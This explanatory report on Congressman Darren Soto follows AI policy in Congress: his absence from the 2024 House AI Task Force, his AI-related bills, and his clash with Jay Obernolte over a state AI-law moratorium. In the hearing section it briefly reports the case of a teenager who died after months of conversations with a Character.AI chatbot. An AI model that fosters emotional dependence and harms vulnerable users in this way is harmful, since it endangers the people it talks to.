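# Darren Soto and the 2024 House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

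## The task force, its members and its report

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats in the US House of Representatives who studied AI policy from February to December 2024 and wrote a report for the House's leaders. Darren Soto, a Democrat from Florida, was not a member, though some accounts list him as one. His name is not among the 24 that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced when they set up the task force on 20 February 2024 (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). A press release of 17 December, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), lists the same 24 names, so he did not join later as a replacement.

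Soto is a lawyer from Kissimmee who has represented the Ninth Congressional District, in central Florida, since January 2017. Since 2019 he has sat on the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection, privacy, telecommunications, health and energy. The Office of Darren Soto describes his work in 2023 and 2024 on its website in enough detail to include a water main in downtown St. Cloud, but does not mention the AI task force.

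### How the leaders formed it

The House does most of its legislative work in standing committees, each with authority over certain subjects. AI falls under many of them, so a bill on medical software goes to one committee and a bill on military drones to another. A task force has no authority over bills and cannot send one to the House floor. Congress was still exploring whether and how to regulate AI, according to Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024), and Johnson and Jeffries wanted a common starting point for the committees that would handle regulation.

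Each leader chose 12 members, and the 24 members came from 20 House committees. The leaders asked the group how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI innovation and what "guardrails" might be appropriate against current and emerging threats. They wanted a report with guiding principles, forward-looking recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, and told the members to consult the standing committees while writing it.

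Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who described himself in the announcement as "a recovering Computer Science major", was its co-chair.

| Appointed by Johnson (Republicans) | Appointed by Jeffries (Democrats) |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (California), chair | Ted Lieu (California), co-chair |
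| Darrell Issa (California) | Anna Eshoo (California) |
| French Hill (Arkansas) | Yvette Clarke (New York) |
| Michael Cloud (Texas) | Bill Foster (Illinois) |
| Neal Dunn (Florida) | Suzanne Bonamici (Oregon) |
| Ben Cline (Virginia) | Ami Bera (California) |
| Kat Cammack (Florida) | Don Beyer (Virginia) |
| Scott Franklin (Florida) | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (New York) |
| Michelle Steel (California) | Haley Stevens (Michigan) |
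| Eric Burlison (Missouri) | Sara Jacobs (California) |
| Laurel Lee (Florida) | Valerie Foushee (North Carolina) |
| Rich McCormick (Georgia) | Brittany Pettersen (Colorado) |

Florida had four seats, more than any state except California, which had seven. All four Floridians (Dunn, Cammack, Franklin and Lee) were Republicans, so no Florida Democrat took part.

Soto was not on the task force, but five of its members served with him on the Energy and Commerce Committee in 2024: Republicans Obernolte (the task force's chair), Dunn and Cammack, and Democrats Eshoo and Clarke. The committee was therefore well represented in the task force's work.

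### Soto's earlier task forces

Soto has also helped lead two older, Democrat-only task forces whose remit included AI.

In September 2017, during his first year in Congress, Soto became a co-chair of the New Economy Task Force, according to Sunshine State News' *Darren Soto Joins House Democratic Leadership, Focusing on New Economy* (2017). It was one of five groups the House Democratic Caucus set up to write the party's jobs agenda. The caucus' *Jobs for America Task Forces* lists the group's subjects as rapidly advancing technology, artificial intelligence, advanced manufacturing and training for future jobs. Soto's co-chairs were Suzan DelBene, Debbie Dingell and Raja Krishnamoorthi. Beyer and Bera, who later joined the 2024 task force, co-chaired two of the other groups, on wages and on access to work.

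The second body was the Technology Task Force of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats. Soto was one of its four co-chairs in 2019, when the New Democrat Coalition (2019) published its goals of promoting emerging technologies, extending broadband and updating privacy law. In his statement, Soto listed artificial intelligence with internet privacy, net neutrality and cryptocurrency. Foster, a member of that group, later joined the 2024 task force, but Soto did not. There is no evidence that either of these posts led to the mistaken belief about 2024.

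### The sessions

The task force did much of its work by questioning more than one hundred experts, including AI executives, in roundtables and panels on single subjects. Obernolte called these sessions hearings. He announced the upcoming 16th hearing while the report was still in preparation, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

Appendix II of the final report lists the witnesses but does not record what the members asked or argued. Anyone quoting Soto from a session would need another source.

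The same gap affects the actual members, whose influence on the text is visible mainly through their own accounts. One of the fuller accounts is a press release from Sara Jacobs' office. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Secures Key Wins in Bipartisan AI Task Force Report* (2024) credited her with principles and recommendations on stronger sectoral agencies, privacy, bias, transparency, global AI governance, oversight of weapons systems and equitable access. Politicians write such releases to claim credit, and an outsider cannot check from the appendix how much of this was her doing. The list is still a useful guide to what one Democrat on the task force wanted in the report.

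### The final report

Johnson and Jeffries received the final report on 17 December 2024. The Office of Rep. Clarke (2024) put its length at 253 pages, while Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, counted 273. The difference is probably due to front matter and page numbering.

The report has 15 chapters. Ten cover issues that affect the whole economy: government use of AI, federal preemption (whether federal law should override state law), data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, and open and closed AI systems. The other five cover energy and data centers, small business, agriculture, health care, and financial services. Each chapter has findings about the current situation and recommendations for Congress or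 federal agencies. The chapters contain 66 findings and 89 recommendations, although the covering letter gives the number of recommendations as 85.

Seven principles sit above the chapters:

- Work out whether an AI issue is new. Some problems exist only because of AI, some are old problems that AI has changed, and others already fall under laws that apply whatever tool a person uses.
- Promote AI innovation.
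- Protect against AI's risks and harms.
- Equip the government itself to use AI.
- Keep a sectoral structure for regulation.
- Proceed in increments.
- Keep people at the center of AI policy.

Most of these would have drawn little dissent from either party. The two that commit Congress to something are sectoral regulation and incrementalism.

Sectoral regulation means leaving AI to the agencies that already regulate each field. The Food and Drug Administration would judge AI in medical devices and banking regulators would judge AI in lending decisions, and Congress would not create a single AI regulator above them. The argument for this is that the danger of software depends heavily on its use. An error that is trivial in a video game may kill someone in a hospital, and the people who know how to test for such dangerous errors already work at the FDA. The European Union instead has one statute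 for all sectors, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and imposes stricter duties on riskier systems.

The sectoral approach has two weaknesses. A general-purpose chatbot can give the same person medical, legal and financial advice, and it isn't clear which agency is responsible for the underlying model. This is the harder problem, and more money for existing agencies doesn't solve it. Agencies also differ greatly in how well they understand AI. The task force addressed this second weakness by recommending that Congress give sectoral regulators the tools and expertise to deal with AI in their own fields. Jacobs's office listed the capacity of these agencies first among her wins, which suggests that at least some Democrats would accept the sectoral approach only if the agencies became stronger.

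The members preferred small, narrow measures that later Congresses could revise, because they thought AI was changing too quickly for any one law to be Congress's last word. Lieu acknowledged this uncertainty in the December release, saying of the members that "we don't know what we don't know". The drawback of this approach is delay, since small steps protect people only if Congress takes them, and the task force had no power to make it do so.

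The task force's members found limited evidence for restricting open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. For synthetic images, audio and video, they found no single technical method that could reliably establish what is authentic, and they advised Congress to address demonstrable harms before speculative ones. They were firmer on civil rights and wanted people involved whenever AI contributes to highly consequential decisions, to catch and correct its mistakes.

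Several chapters deal with subjects that fall largely under the Energy and Commerce Committee. The task force wanted privacy laws that apply generally and do not single out one technology. It supported work on liability standards in health care, since it is often unclear who is liable when a doctor follows a faulty AI recommendation. It also asked for better tracking of the electricity that data centers use, and recommended that the customers who benefit from new power infrastructure bear most of its cost. Soto did not help write these recommendations, but many of them were in effect addressed to the committee on which he sat.

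The task force left some of the hardest subjects for later. Authors and artists were suing AI companies for using their work as training data, and the members noted that many intellectual property questions were before the courts and that it was unclear whether Congress needed to act on all of them. They asked for further study before Congress settled how federal and state AI laws should fit together. The law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) that the members did not endorse particular bills.

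That last omission is a retreat from the original plan. In February the two leaders promised principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", but the December release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries describes the finished report as having only the first two. Kudrin and colleagues judged that the report fulfilled the task force's purpose of detailing the regulatory standards and congressional actions that AI required. This seems generous, because a committee that receives a recommendation to "explore" or "monitor" something knows where to look but must still decide almost everything that a statute would have to contain. However, 24 members with such different politics probably could not have agreed on statutory text in ten months, and a list of 89 recommendations with support from both parties was more than the House had before.

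It was also unclear who would press the committees to use the report. According to DLA Piper, Obernolte could not say for certain at the press conference on 17 December what would become of the task force. Two of its members were about to leave Congress in any case, because Eshoo was retiring and Steel had lost her seat in November.

### Statements on the day of release

Members of the task force soon commented on the report. Clarke, who had introduced bills on deepfakes and algorithmic bias, said she was pleased with the findings and described the report as a bipartisan product that "wasn't geared to detail specific legislative recommendations". In a statement from her office, *Rep. Foushee and Members of the Bipartisan House Task Force* (2024), Foushee called the report a critical first step. Jacobs said at the press conference that Congress "just wasn't keeping up with" new technologies,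 and that this was one of the reasons she had first run for office.

Soto's website has no response to the report. The only December 2024 item in the Office of Darren Soto's *Press Releases* is from December 23, six days after the report came out. It describes a letter in which Soto and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, another Florida Democrat, urged the Biden administration to extend temporary protection from deportation for Venezuelans. The office's *In the News* page, which collects press coverage of Soto, has no entries between August 2024 and July 2025.

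## Soto's AI bills and committee work

Soto's record on AI consists mostly of bills. He has sponsored two that deal with AI directly. The Consumer Safety Technology Act would have a federal safety agency try out AI, and the AI JOBS Act would have the Labor Department study AI's effect on workers. The House has passed the first, but neither has become law. One news report linked a third bill, the SHIELD Act, to AI, though its text contains no mention of AI.

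### The Consumer Safety Technology Act

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency that tracks injuries from products and oversees recalls. It has authority over more than 15,000 consumer products, according to *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill. The committee argued that online shopping has made the CPSC's work harder because the agency must also look for unsafe goods among e-commerce shipments entering the country.

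Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Consumer Safety Technology Act*, the text that the House passed in July 2025, the CPSC would have one year from the bill's enactment to set up a pilot program. It would have to use AI for at least one of four purposes:

- tracking trends in injuries from consumer products
- identifying hazards in those products
- monitoring shops and websites for recalled products, new or used, that are still on sale
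- identifying products that the law requires the United States to refuse at the border

The bill requires only one use of AI, so the CPSC could comply with a program that sorts injury reports and does not cover imports or online sales. The bill defines "consumer product" and "token" but not "artificial intelligence", so the agency would also have to decide what counts as AI.

The case for the third use is the clearest. In 2020, Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, told the House about the Rock 'n Play, an inclined infant sleeper made by Fisher-Price. Investigators had linked it and similar sleepers to dozens of infant deaths. Months after the sleepers were recalled, Consumer Reports still found them for sale on Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist. Software can fairly easily search millions of such listings, which would take people a long time.

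During the pilot, the CPSC would have to consult AI and data specialists, cybersecurity experts, retailers, manufacturers and consumer safety organizations, and it could add anyone else it thought appropriate. Retailers and manufacturers know a great deal about how products fail, but because the software would check their products, they also have a reason to prefer a tool that flags fewer of them.

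The CPSC would have a year after the pilot ends to publish a report and send it to Energy and Commerce and to the Senate Commerce Committee. The report would have to give the pilot's findings and data, including how much AI had improved the agency's safety work. The bill does not set the pilot's length, so the report has no firm due date. If starting the pilot, running it and writing the report each took a year, Congress would receive the report three years after enactment.

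The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that the bill would create no new budget authority, so the CPSC would have to pay for the pilot from its existing funds.

The bill's other two parts would have the Commerce Department study how blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, could help prevent fraud, and have the Federal Trade Commission report on deceptive dealing in digital tokens.

CPSC commissioner Boyle (2025) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that she was "very encouraged" by the plan. She quoted Soto's argument that "the crooks already have artificial intelligence" and that the police therefore need it too. This is a good argument for giving investigators better tools, but it doesn't show whether AI would find dangerous products more reliably than the CPSC's current methods, a question the pilot is supposed to settle.

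### The bill's path through Congress

The Congressional Record's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2020) credits the AI part of the bill to Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, not to Soto. Soto had co-written the proposal for the blockchain study with Brett Guthrie and Doris Matsui, and the proposal for the token report with Warren Davidson. Energy and Commerce merged the three proposals into McNerney's bill, H.R. 8128, in September 2020.

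| Bill | Lead sponsor | In the House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8128 | McNerney | Passed 29 September 2020 | Did not advance in the Senate |
| H.R. 3723 | McNerney | Passed June 2021 | Did not become law |
| H.R. 4814 | Soto | Passed 2024 | Did not become law |
| H.R. 1770 | Soto | Passed 14 July 2025 | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

The House passed the 2020 version by voice vote, and it reached the Senate Commerce Committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Safety Technology Act*. Burgess told the House in a 2021 speech, transcribed by Vote Smart, that the bill had failed to advance in the Senate. By then McNerney had reintroduced it with Burgess, Soto, Guthrie and Davidson, and the House passed it again that June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer Safety Technology Act*.

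Soto took over as lead sponsor in the 2023–2024 Congress, after McNerney left the House. He introduced H.R. 4814 with Burgess, Guthrie and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. An Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on 27 September 2023. The five witnesses were two representatives of the auto repair trade, a lawyer, a consumer advocate and an expert on event venues, so the AI pilot was probably not the hearing's main subject. The Congressional Record's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* shows that Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, brought the bill to the floor in 2024 under suspension of the rules. The House generally uses this procedure, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, for bills that few members oppose. The House passed the bill, but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

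Soto introduced the current version, H.R. 1770, on 3 March 2025 with Trahan and Kathy Castor, another Florida Democrat. Energy and Commerce approved it the next day by voice vote, without amendment, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, later cosponsored it. The committee's report describes the bill's goal as a safety standard for retractable awnings, which the bill does not mention.

The AI pilot has barely changed since 2020. The wording of the four permitted uses is identical, and the main difference is that the CPSC would now have a year to report, up from 180 days in the 2020 bill. The wording is so general that the bill hasn't needed a rewrite through several generations of AI. It also means that Congress has added nothing about problems that have since become much more familiar, such as AI systems producing false statements that sound confident.

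H.R. 1770 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 15 July 2025. Two committee members, John Curtis (R-Utah) and Lisa Blunt Rochester (D-Delaware), introduced a companion bill, S. 2766, on 10 September. Curtis's office presented it as a way to catch dangerous products before they hurt families.

Neither bill seems to have moved since. In May 2026, OurCongress' *Consumer Safety Technology Act* still listed the July 2025 referral as the latest action on H.R. 1770, and in July 2026, PolicySoup's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* still listed S. 2766 as in committee. In late November 2026, the Office of Rep. Darren Soto's *Finance & Technology* page reported the House vote but no later progress. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

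### The AI JOBS Act

Soto's older AI bill, H.R. 827, the Artificial Intelligence Job Opportunities and Background Summary Act, or AI JOBS Act, has made less progress. He introduced it on 28 January 2019. It would have required the Labor Department to report to Congress on AI and the American workforce within a year of enactment. The department would have worked with businesses and educational institutions, according to *Rep. Soto Introduces Bipartisan AI Jobs Act of 2019* (Office of Rep. Darren Soto, 2019).

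In *Testimony of Congressman Darren Soto*, Soto told the House Education and Labor Committee that he wanted the department's report to use data to identify the industries AI was likely to expand most and the demographic groups that might gain career opportunities. The bill began by stating that technology can improve lives but also disrupt jobs, and that the country should therefore encourage innovation while training and retraining workers.

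The bill would not have funded retraining or protected jobs. The case for it was that Congress cannot sensibly design such programs until it knows which workers will need them. The bill's weakness was that it asked for only one report. If Congress had passed it in early 2019, the department would have finished the report in early 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and much of the forecast would soon have been out of date.

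The bill did not obviously lack support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI JOBS Act of 2019* (2019) lists nine members who joined Soto in introducing it. They included Republicans Elise Stefanik and Mike Gallagher, as well as Raja Krishnamoorthi and Debbie Dingell, who had both led the New Economy Task Force with Soto. The list eventually grew to 11 Democrats and 6 Republicans. The New Democrat Coalition endorsed the bill in October 2019, in its first group of technology endorsements of that Congress.

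The AI JOBS Act of 2019 never left committee. ProPublica's *AI JOBS Act of 2019* lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to Education and Labor on the same day, and LegiScan's *AI JOBS Act of 2019* marks it as dead. Soto did not sit on that committee, so he could only testify before it as a visitor. The Consumer Safety Technology Act went to his own committee, which may be part of the reason it has done better.

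Soto had already introduced the bill once, as LegiScan's *AI JOBS Act of 2018* shows. He introduced it again on 1 February 2022. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–31* shows that at about the same time he offered its text as an addition to a much larger bill. In July 2023 he introduced the Jobs of the Future Act, which would have had the National Science Foundation work on the report with the Labor Department. Soto said the study would help local communities prepare for AI's effects on work and the economy, according to Florida Daily's *Feds Need to Look at How AI Will Impact the U.S. Workforce*. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.827 in Other Congresses* shows no action on that version after its referral to two committees.

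### The SHIELD Act

Soto introduced the Stopping Hijacking of Identity Expressly for Libel on Domains (SHIELD) Act, H.R. 8463, on 17 May 2024. The bill is about impersonation. He introduced it after News 6, an Orlando television station, reported on people in central Florida whose social media accounts had been taken over.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SHIELD Act* (2024) would let a person sue in federal court over libelous, slanderous or criminal material that someone posted using the person's identity, without permission and in a way that suggests the person is the source. This would cover both a hijacked account and a new account that a stranger opens in the victim's name. A victim who wins could recover actual damages and legal costs, and the court could order a platform to publish a notice that the material came from someone else.

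The SHIELD Act's most contentious provision would let victims of impersonation sue the platform as well as the impostor. It would do this by making an exception to Section 230 of the Communications Act, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Victims often cannot identify the impostor, and the platform may be the only party they can find. But the bill does not expressly require that the platform knew about the post or ignored a complaint. A large platform cannot check who really wrote every post, so it might respond by removing a good deal of lawful material.

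Guillamont (2024), in *Legal Protections for Libelous Social Media use Proposed by Soto*, connected the bill to generative AI, which has made false content much easier to produce. This is reasonable background, but the bill could cover a typed sentence posted from a stolen account as well as a fabricated video, because the method of production makes no difference. Soto's announcement, *Soto Introduces SHIELD Act to Protect Victims of Online Identity Theft* (Office of Rep. Darren Soto, 2024), does not mention AI either. In it, he argued that the internet had changed greatly in the nearly 30 years since Congress passed the Communications Decency Act, which created Section 230. The SHIELD Act is best described as a bill on online identity and platform liability.

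Soto presented the SHIELD Act to the Innovation, Data and Commerce Subcommittee on 23 May 2024. ClickOrlando's *Updated SHIELD Act hits US House subcommittee, fights identity theft online* (2024) reported that this brought the bill closer to a vote of the full House. ClickOrlando is the website of News 6, which had worked with Soto on the issue. Its report was too optimistic, as BillSponsor's *SHIELD Act* lists no action after the day the bill was introduced.

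### Hearings in 2023 and 2024

Energy and Commerce and its subcommittees held several hearings on AI in the months before House leaders formed the task force, including sessions on energy, communications and health care. Two others took a broader view. One was a session of the Innovation, Data and Commerce Subcommittee on 18 October 2023, on data and the foundations for using AI. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Safeguarding Data and Innovation"* (2023) names five witnesses:

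- Victoria Espinel, head of the software industry group BSA
- Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies
- Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission
- Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective
- Clark Gregg, an actor who appeared for the performers' union SAG-AFTRA

The other was a full committee hearing on 13 December 2023, where officials from the Departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services testified (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Hearing on "Leveraging Agency Expertise to Foster American AI Leadership and Innovation"*, 2023). The hearing was based on the premise that existing agencies already have much of the knowledge needed to handle AI. The sectoral regulation that the task force endorsed a year later has the same premise.

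There is no confirmed remark by Soto from either hearing. The committee Democrats' pages link to opening statements by Pallone, and for October also by Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, but do not list which other members asked questions. Soto's committee membership does not show that he spoke, since members can stay silent or miss a hearing. He did speak about stolen identities in April 2024, when he described the cases of the central Floridians to the Communications and Technology Subcommittee and promised a bill. This led to the SHIELD Act.

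### The bills and the task force's recommendations

The CPSC pilot fits well with the task force's calls for a government equipped to use AI and for stronger sectoral regulators. The CPSC is a sectoral regulator, and running the pilot would teach its staff something about AI's uses and failures. The pilot would also end with a report to Congress, which suits the task force's incremental approach.

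The bill matches the task force's views less closely on resources and safeguards. It would give the CPSC a task but no new money, so the agency couldn't hire many specialists and would lack much of the capacity the task force had in mind. The task force also wanted people involved in highly consequential decisions, but the bill doesn't require an employee to check the software's conclusions before the CPSC acts on them. This matters little if the software only looks for trends in injury data, but a mistaken match at the border could stop a legitimate shipment.

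The task force's final report and Soto's workforce bill overlap mainly in subject. The report covers education and the workforce in a single chapter, and Soto's bill also paired AI's effect on jobs with training. The task force relied heavily on expert testimony, while Soto wanted a Labor Department study that would collect data on industries and groups of workers. That data would have been useful to the task force, but Congress had never ordered the study.

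None of this shows that Soto influenced the final report. The pilot dates from 2020 and the first jobs bill from 2018, so the task force inspired neither. Yvette Clarke cosponsored the AI JOBS Act in 2019 and sat on the task force in 2024, but there is no evidence that she or anyone else carried Soto's proposals into its work. Many members of both parties wanted agencies to try AI and wanted better information about jobs, and they could easily have reached the same ideas separately.

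## The dispute over state AI laws

The task force left open whether a federal AI law should override state laws, a question that soon divided Congress. The final report's chapter on preemption describes benefits and drawbacks. A single national rule spares companies from learning as many as 50 sets of duties. But states can often act sooner than Congress, try different rules, and learn from one another's mistakes.

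Congress can preempt state AI laws entirely or only on some matters. It can also set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. The task force did not choose among these options. The chapter's only recommendation was a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI across sectors.

Less than five months after the final report came out, House Republicans proposed stopping states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, without waiting for such a study.

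### The moratorium

Soto's committee approved the moratorium on 14 May as part of the 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states and local governments from enforcing laws that impose requirements on AI or automated decision systems, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's technology blog. Automated decision systems include software that scores job applicants or borrowers. The ban would have covered existing laws as well as new ones, so Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 law on AI in high-stakes decisions, and New York City would probably have had to stop requiring bias audits of hiring software.

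The ban exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI, as well as general laws that treated AI like other technology with comparable functions. The House later added an exemption for laws that impose criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that this change addressed the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass such bills by a simple majority. However, the Senate's Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions extraneous to the budget. The committee's bill also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with AI, according to Axios (2025). Tech Policy Press suggested that Republicans were preparing to argue that the moratorium would help the department buy AI systems, an argument it expected critics to find contrived.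 That criticism would be fair, since states generally cannot dictate how a federal agency runs its own computers.

Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) shows that it failed by 24 votes to 29. The record gives only totals, but the committee's 24 Democrats were united against the moratorium, so Soto must have voted for it to be removed, as must Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two former task force members who were by then on the committee.

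The full House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Soto and every other Democrat voted against it. His vote is weak evidence of his views on AI because Democrats had many reasons to oppose the bill, which also cut taxes and Medicaid spending and funded immigration enforcement. The vote on Pallone's amendment is better evidence, since it concerned only the moratorium.

In the Senate, Republicans led by Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, to fit the budget rules. A compromise that would have shortened it to five years fell apart. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and the budget bill became law three days later without it. Soto had voted against the final version too.

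### Obernolte's case

An Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on 21 May 2025, a week after the committee approved the moratorium and a day before the House vote. Obernolte and Soto, who both sit on the subcommittee, spoke one after the other. The transcript is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

Obernolte said he felt obliged to speak as the former chair of a bipartisan task force, and that it hurt him to hear people call the moratorium divisive and partisan. He then answered the main objections to it.

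He first answered the charge that Republicans had slipped the measure in at the last minute, saying the matter had become urgent because state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in the first five months of 2025. He also argued that spending $500 million on AI for the federal government made no sense while state laws could interfere with the work.

Democrats had called the moratorium a giveaway to large technology companies. Obernolte replied that those companies could cope with a thousand different state laws, but that "two innovators in a garage" trying to start the next OpenAI or Google could not.

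He answered the objection that the moratorium would suspend consumer protection with "read the freaking bill". States could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws against fraud and deceptive business practices.

He conceded most on the length of the ban. He said that nobody wanted it to last ten years and that he would love to see it last "months, not years", but that a long ban would push everyone to negotiate. He gave privacy law as a warning. Several states had passed their own privacy laws before Congress acted, had grown attached to them and were now the main opponents of a national standard. He wanted to prevent the same outcome with AI.

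Three of the four witnesses broadly agreed with him. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said the Chamber would support a moratorium. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, strongly supported one, and Marc Bhargava of the investment firm General Catalyst supported one with reservations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute opposed the idea.

Obernolte's argument about small companies is serious because legal compliance has fixed costs that burden a firm with three employees far more than one with thirty thousand. But his figure of a thousand bills exaggerates the problem because most state bills never become law. Kak added that small developers need some of the rules that large companies resist. A startup that builds on another company's model often cannot find out what data went into it, and a disclosure law could require the larger company to say.

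His appeal to the task force is weaker, because its members had not endorsed a moratorium of any length. He had a stronger case at the end, when he asked Congress to enact some of the final report's proposals with support from both parties.

### Soto's reply

Soto opened by saying that AI, used correctly, makes workers and businesses more productive and could help with some very hard problems. He also accepted much of Obernolte's premise. The Energy and Commerce Committee draws its authority from Congress's power over interstate commerce, and Soto said the committee's job was to write a law that "suits the whole Nation".

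Soto disagreed about what should happen until Congress writes a federal law. He said bills on privacy, social media, autonomous vehicles and AI take "forever" to get through Congress, "which is why the States play a key role in the meantime". He mentioned one recent success, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But he said Republican leaders had blocked the privacy bill at the last moment the year before, and that many bills ran into trouble in the Senate. He called it "untenable" to suspend state laws under those conditions.

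He then turned to Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old ninth-grader at Orlando Christian Prep who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Setzer's mother sued the company that October. Soto called the case "a tragic story of an AI chatbot gone wrong" and asked Kak how Congress could protect children while keeping the right balance on AI. He also told Kak he was sorry for her loss, apparently believing she had known Setzer, though she did not indicate in her reply that she had.

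Kak answered that harms like this one cannot be undone, so the law has to prevent them. She blamed a business model that keeps people engaged by making them emotionally dependent, and she wanted:

- firm limits, so that companies never build the most dangerous products
- notices that tell users they are talking to a machine, with periodic reminders
- limits on the personal data that companies collect
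- an end to advertising and other targeting based on people's behavior

Soto summed this up as disclosure and "certain rules of the road", and said the committee needed to get them done. He cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as the committee's last big law in this area. Section 230, which his SHIELD Act would narrow, dates from the same period, and he said it had made sense when the internet was very new. He added that no set of rules would be perfect and that Congress might have to keep revising them forever. This is close to the incremental approach in the final report, although Soto did not mention the task force.

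He finished by saying that there was "a healthy spot" between protecting children from AI's abuses and letting small businesses and workers use it.

In one of his examples, Soto wrongly said that a Department of Energy supercomputer "came up with" remdesivir, the first antiviral drug against COVID-19, and he described this as quantum computing. Chemists at the drug company Gilead developed remdesivir years before the pandemic, from research on other viruses, and scientists had already tested it against Ebola. Researchers did use the department's Summit supercomputer in early 2020 to screen about 8,000 compounds for ones that might block the COVID-19 virus. Summit was a conventional supercomputer, not a quantum one. The mistake doesn't affect Soto's argument about the states, but his remark is not reliable evidence of what AI can do.

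### Whether the exemption protected consumers

Obernolte was right that the moratorium would have left general consumer law in force. A lawsuit like the Setzer case would probably have survived it, because the boy's mother relied largely on ordinary Florida law, including negligence, product liability and the state's ban on deceptive trade practices. On the day of the hearing, a federal judge in Orlando allowed most of her claims to go ahead.

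But Kak replied to Soto that a lawsuit comes after the harm, and that if general rules were enough, companies would not be releasing so many similar products for children. The protections she proposed, such as a reminder that the user is talking to a machine, make sense only in a law about AI. States could not have enforced such a law under the moratorium. California passed one in October 2025. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human.

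The exemption is therefore an answer to the claim that the moratorium would have abolished consumer protection, but not to the objection that it would have stopped states from adding protections against dangers specific to AI. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, who enforce the general laws, opposed the moratorium in a letter to House leaders on 16 May.

### Whether a moratorium would have hurried Congress

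Obernolte and Soto both used privacy law to support their case. The 2024 bill that Soto had in mind, the American Privacy Rights Act, would have given people national rights over their personal data and overridden most state privacy laws. The Energy and Commerce Committee was due to vote on it in June 2024, but the committee's leaders canceled the session minutes before it was to start, after Republican House leaders objected. Lori Trahan said at the hearing that the Speaker and the majority leader had given in to lobbying by large technology companies.

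Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's Republican chair, replied to Soto that "it goes both ways". Energy and Commerce had approved an earlier privacy bill in 2022, when Democrats controlled the House, and the Democratic leadership had blocked it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi's main concern was that the bill would weaken California's privacy law. Her concern is strong evidence for Obernolte's view that states defend the rules they already have. It doesn't explain the opposition in 2024, which came from Republican leaders who were unlikely to be defending California's law.

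Slowness in Congress could still justify a deadline, as Obernolte argued, but a deadline works only if those who can block a law lose something when the deadline passes. Under the moratorium, opponents of AI regulation would have lost nothing through delay, because they would have been free of state rules for ten years whether or not Congress acted. Only supporters of regulation would have had a reason to hurry. Trahan agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she called the moratorium another disincentive for Congress to act in time.

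A ban of a few months, which Obernolte said he wanted, would have created much more even pressure, but the bill's ban was longer. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's AI law, supported a moratorium but preferred one of two to four years, according to Tech Policy Press.

State laws have not forced Congress to act either. About 20 states have passed broad privacy laws since 2018, but there is still no national one. People in those states at least have some protection while they wait, which is the core of Soto's argument. Events since the hearing have mostly supported him. Almost 16 months later, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. If the moratorium had passed, the states would have spent that time unable to enforce their own AI laws, with no general federal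 law in their place.

### Soto's position since the hearing

Three initiatives since then have drawn on the task force's members or its work. Soto has had no visible part in any of them.

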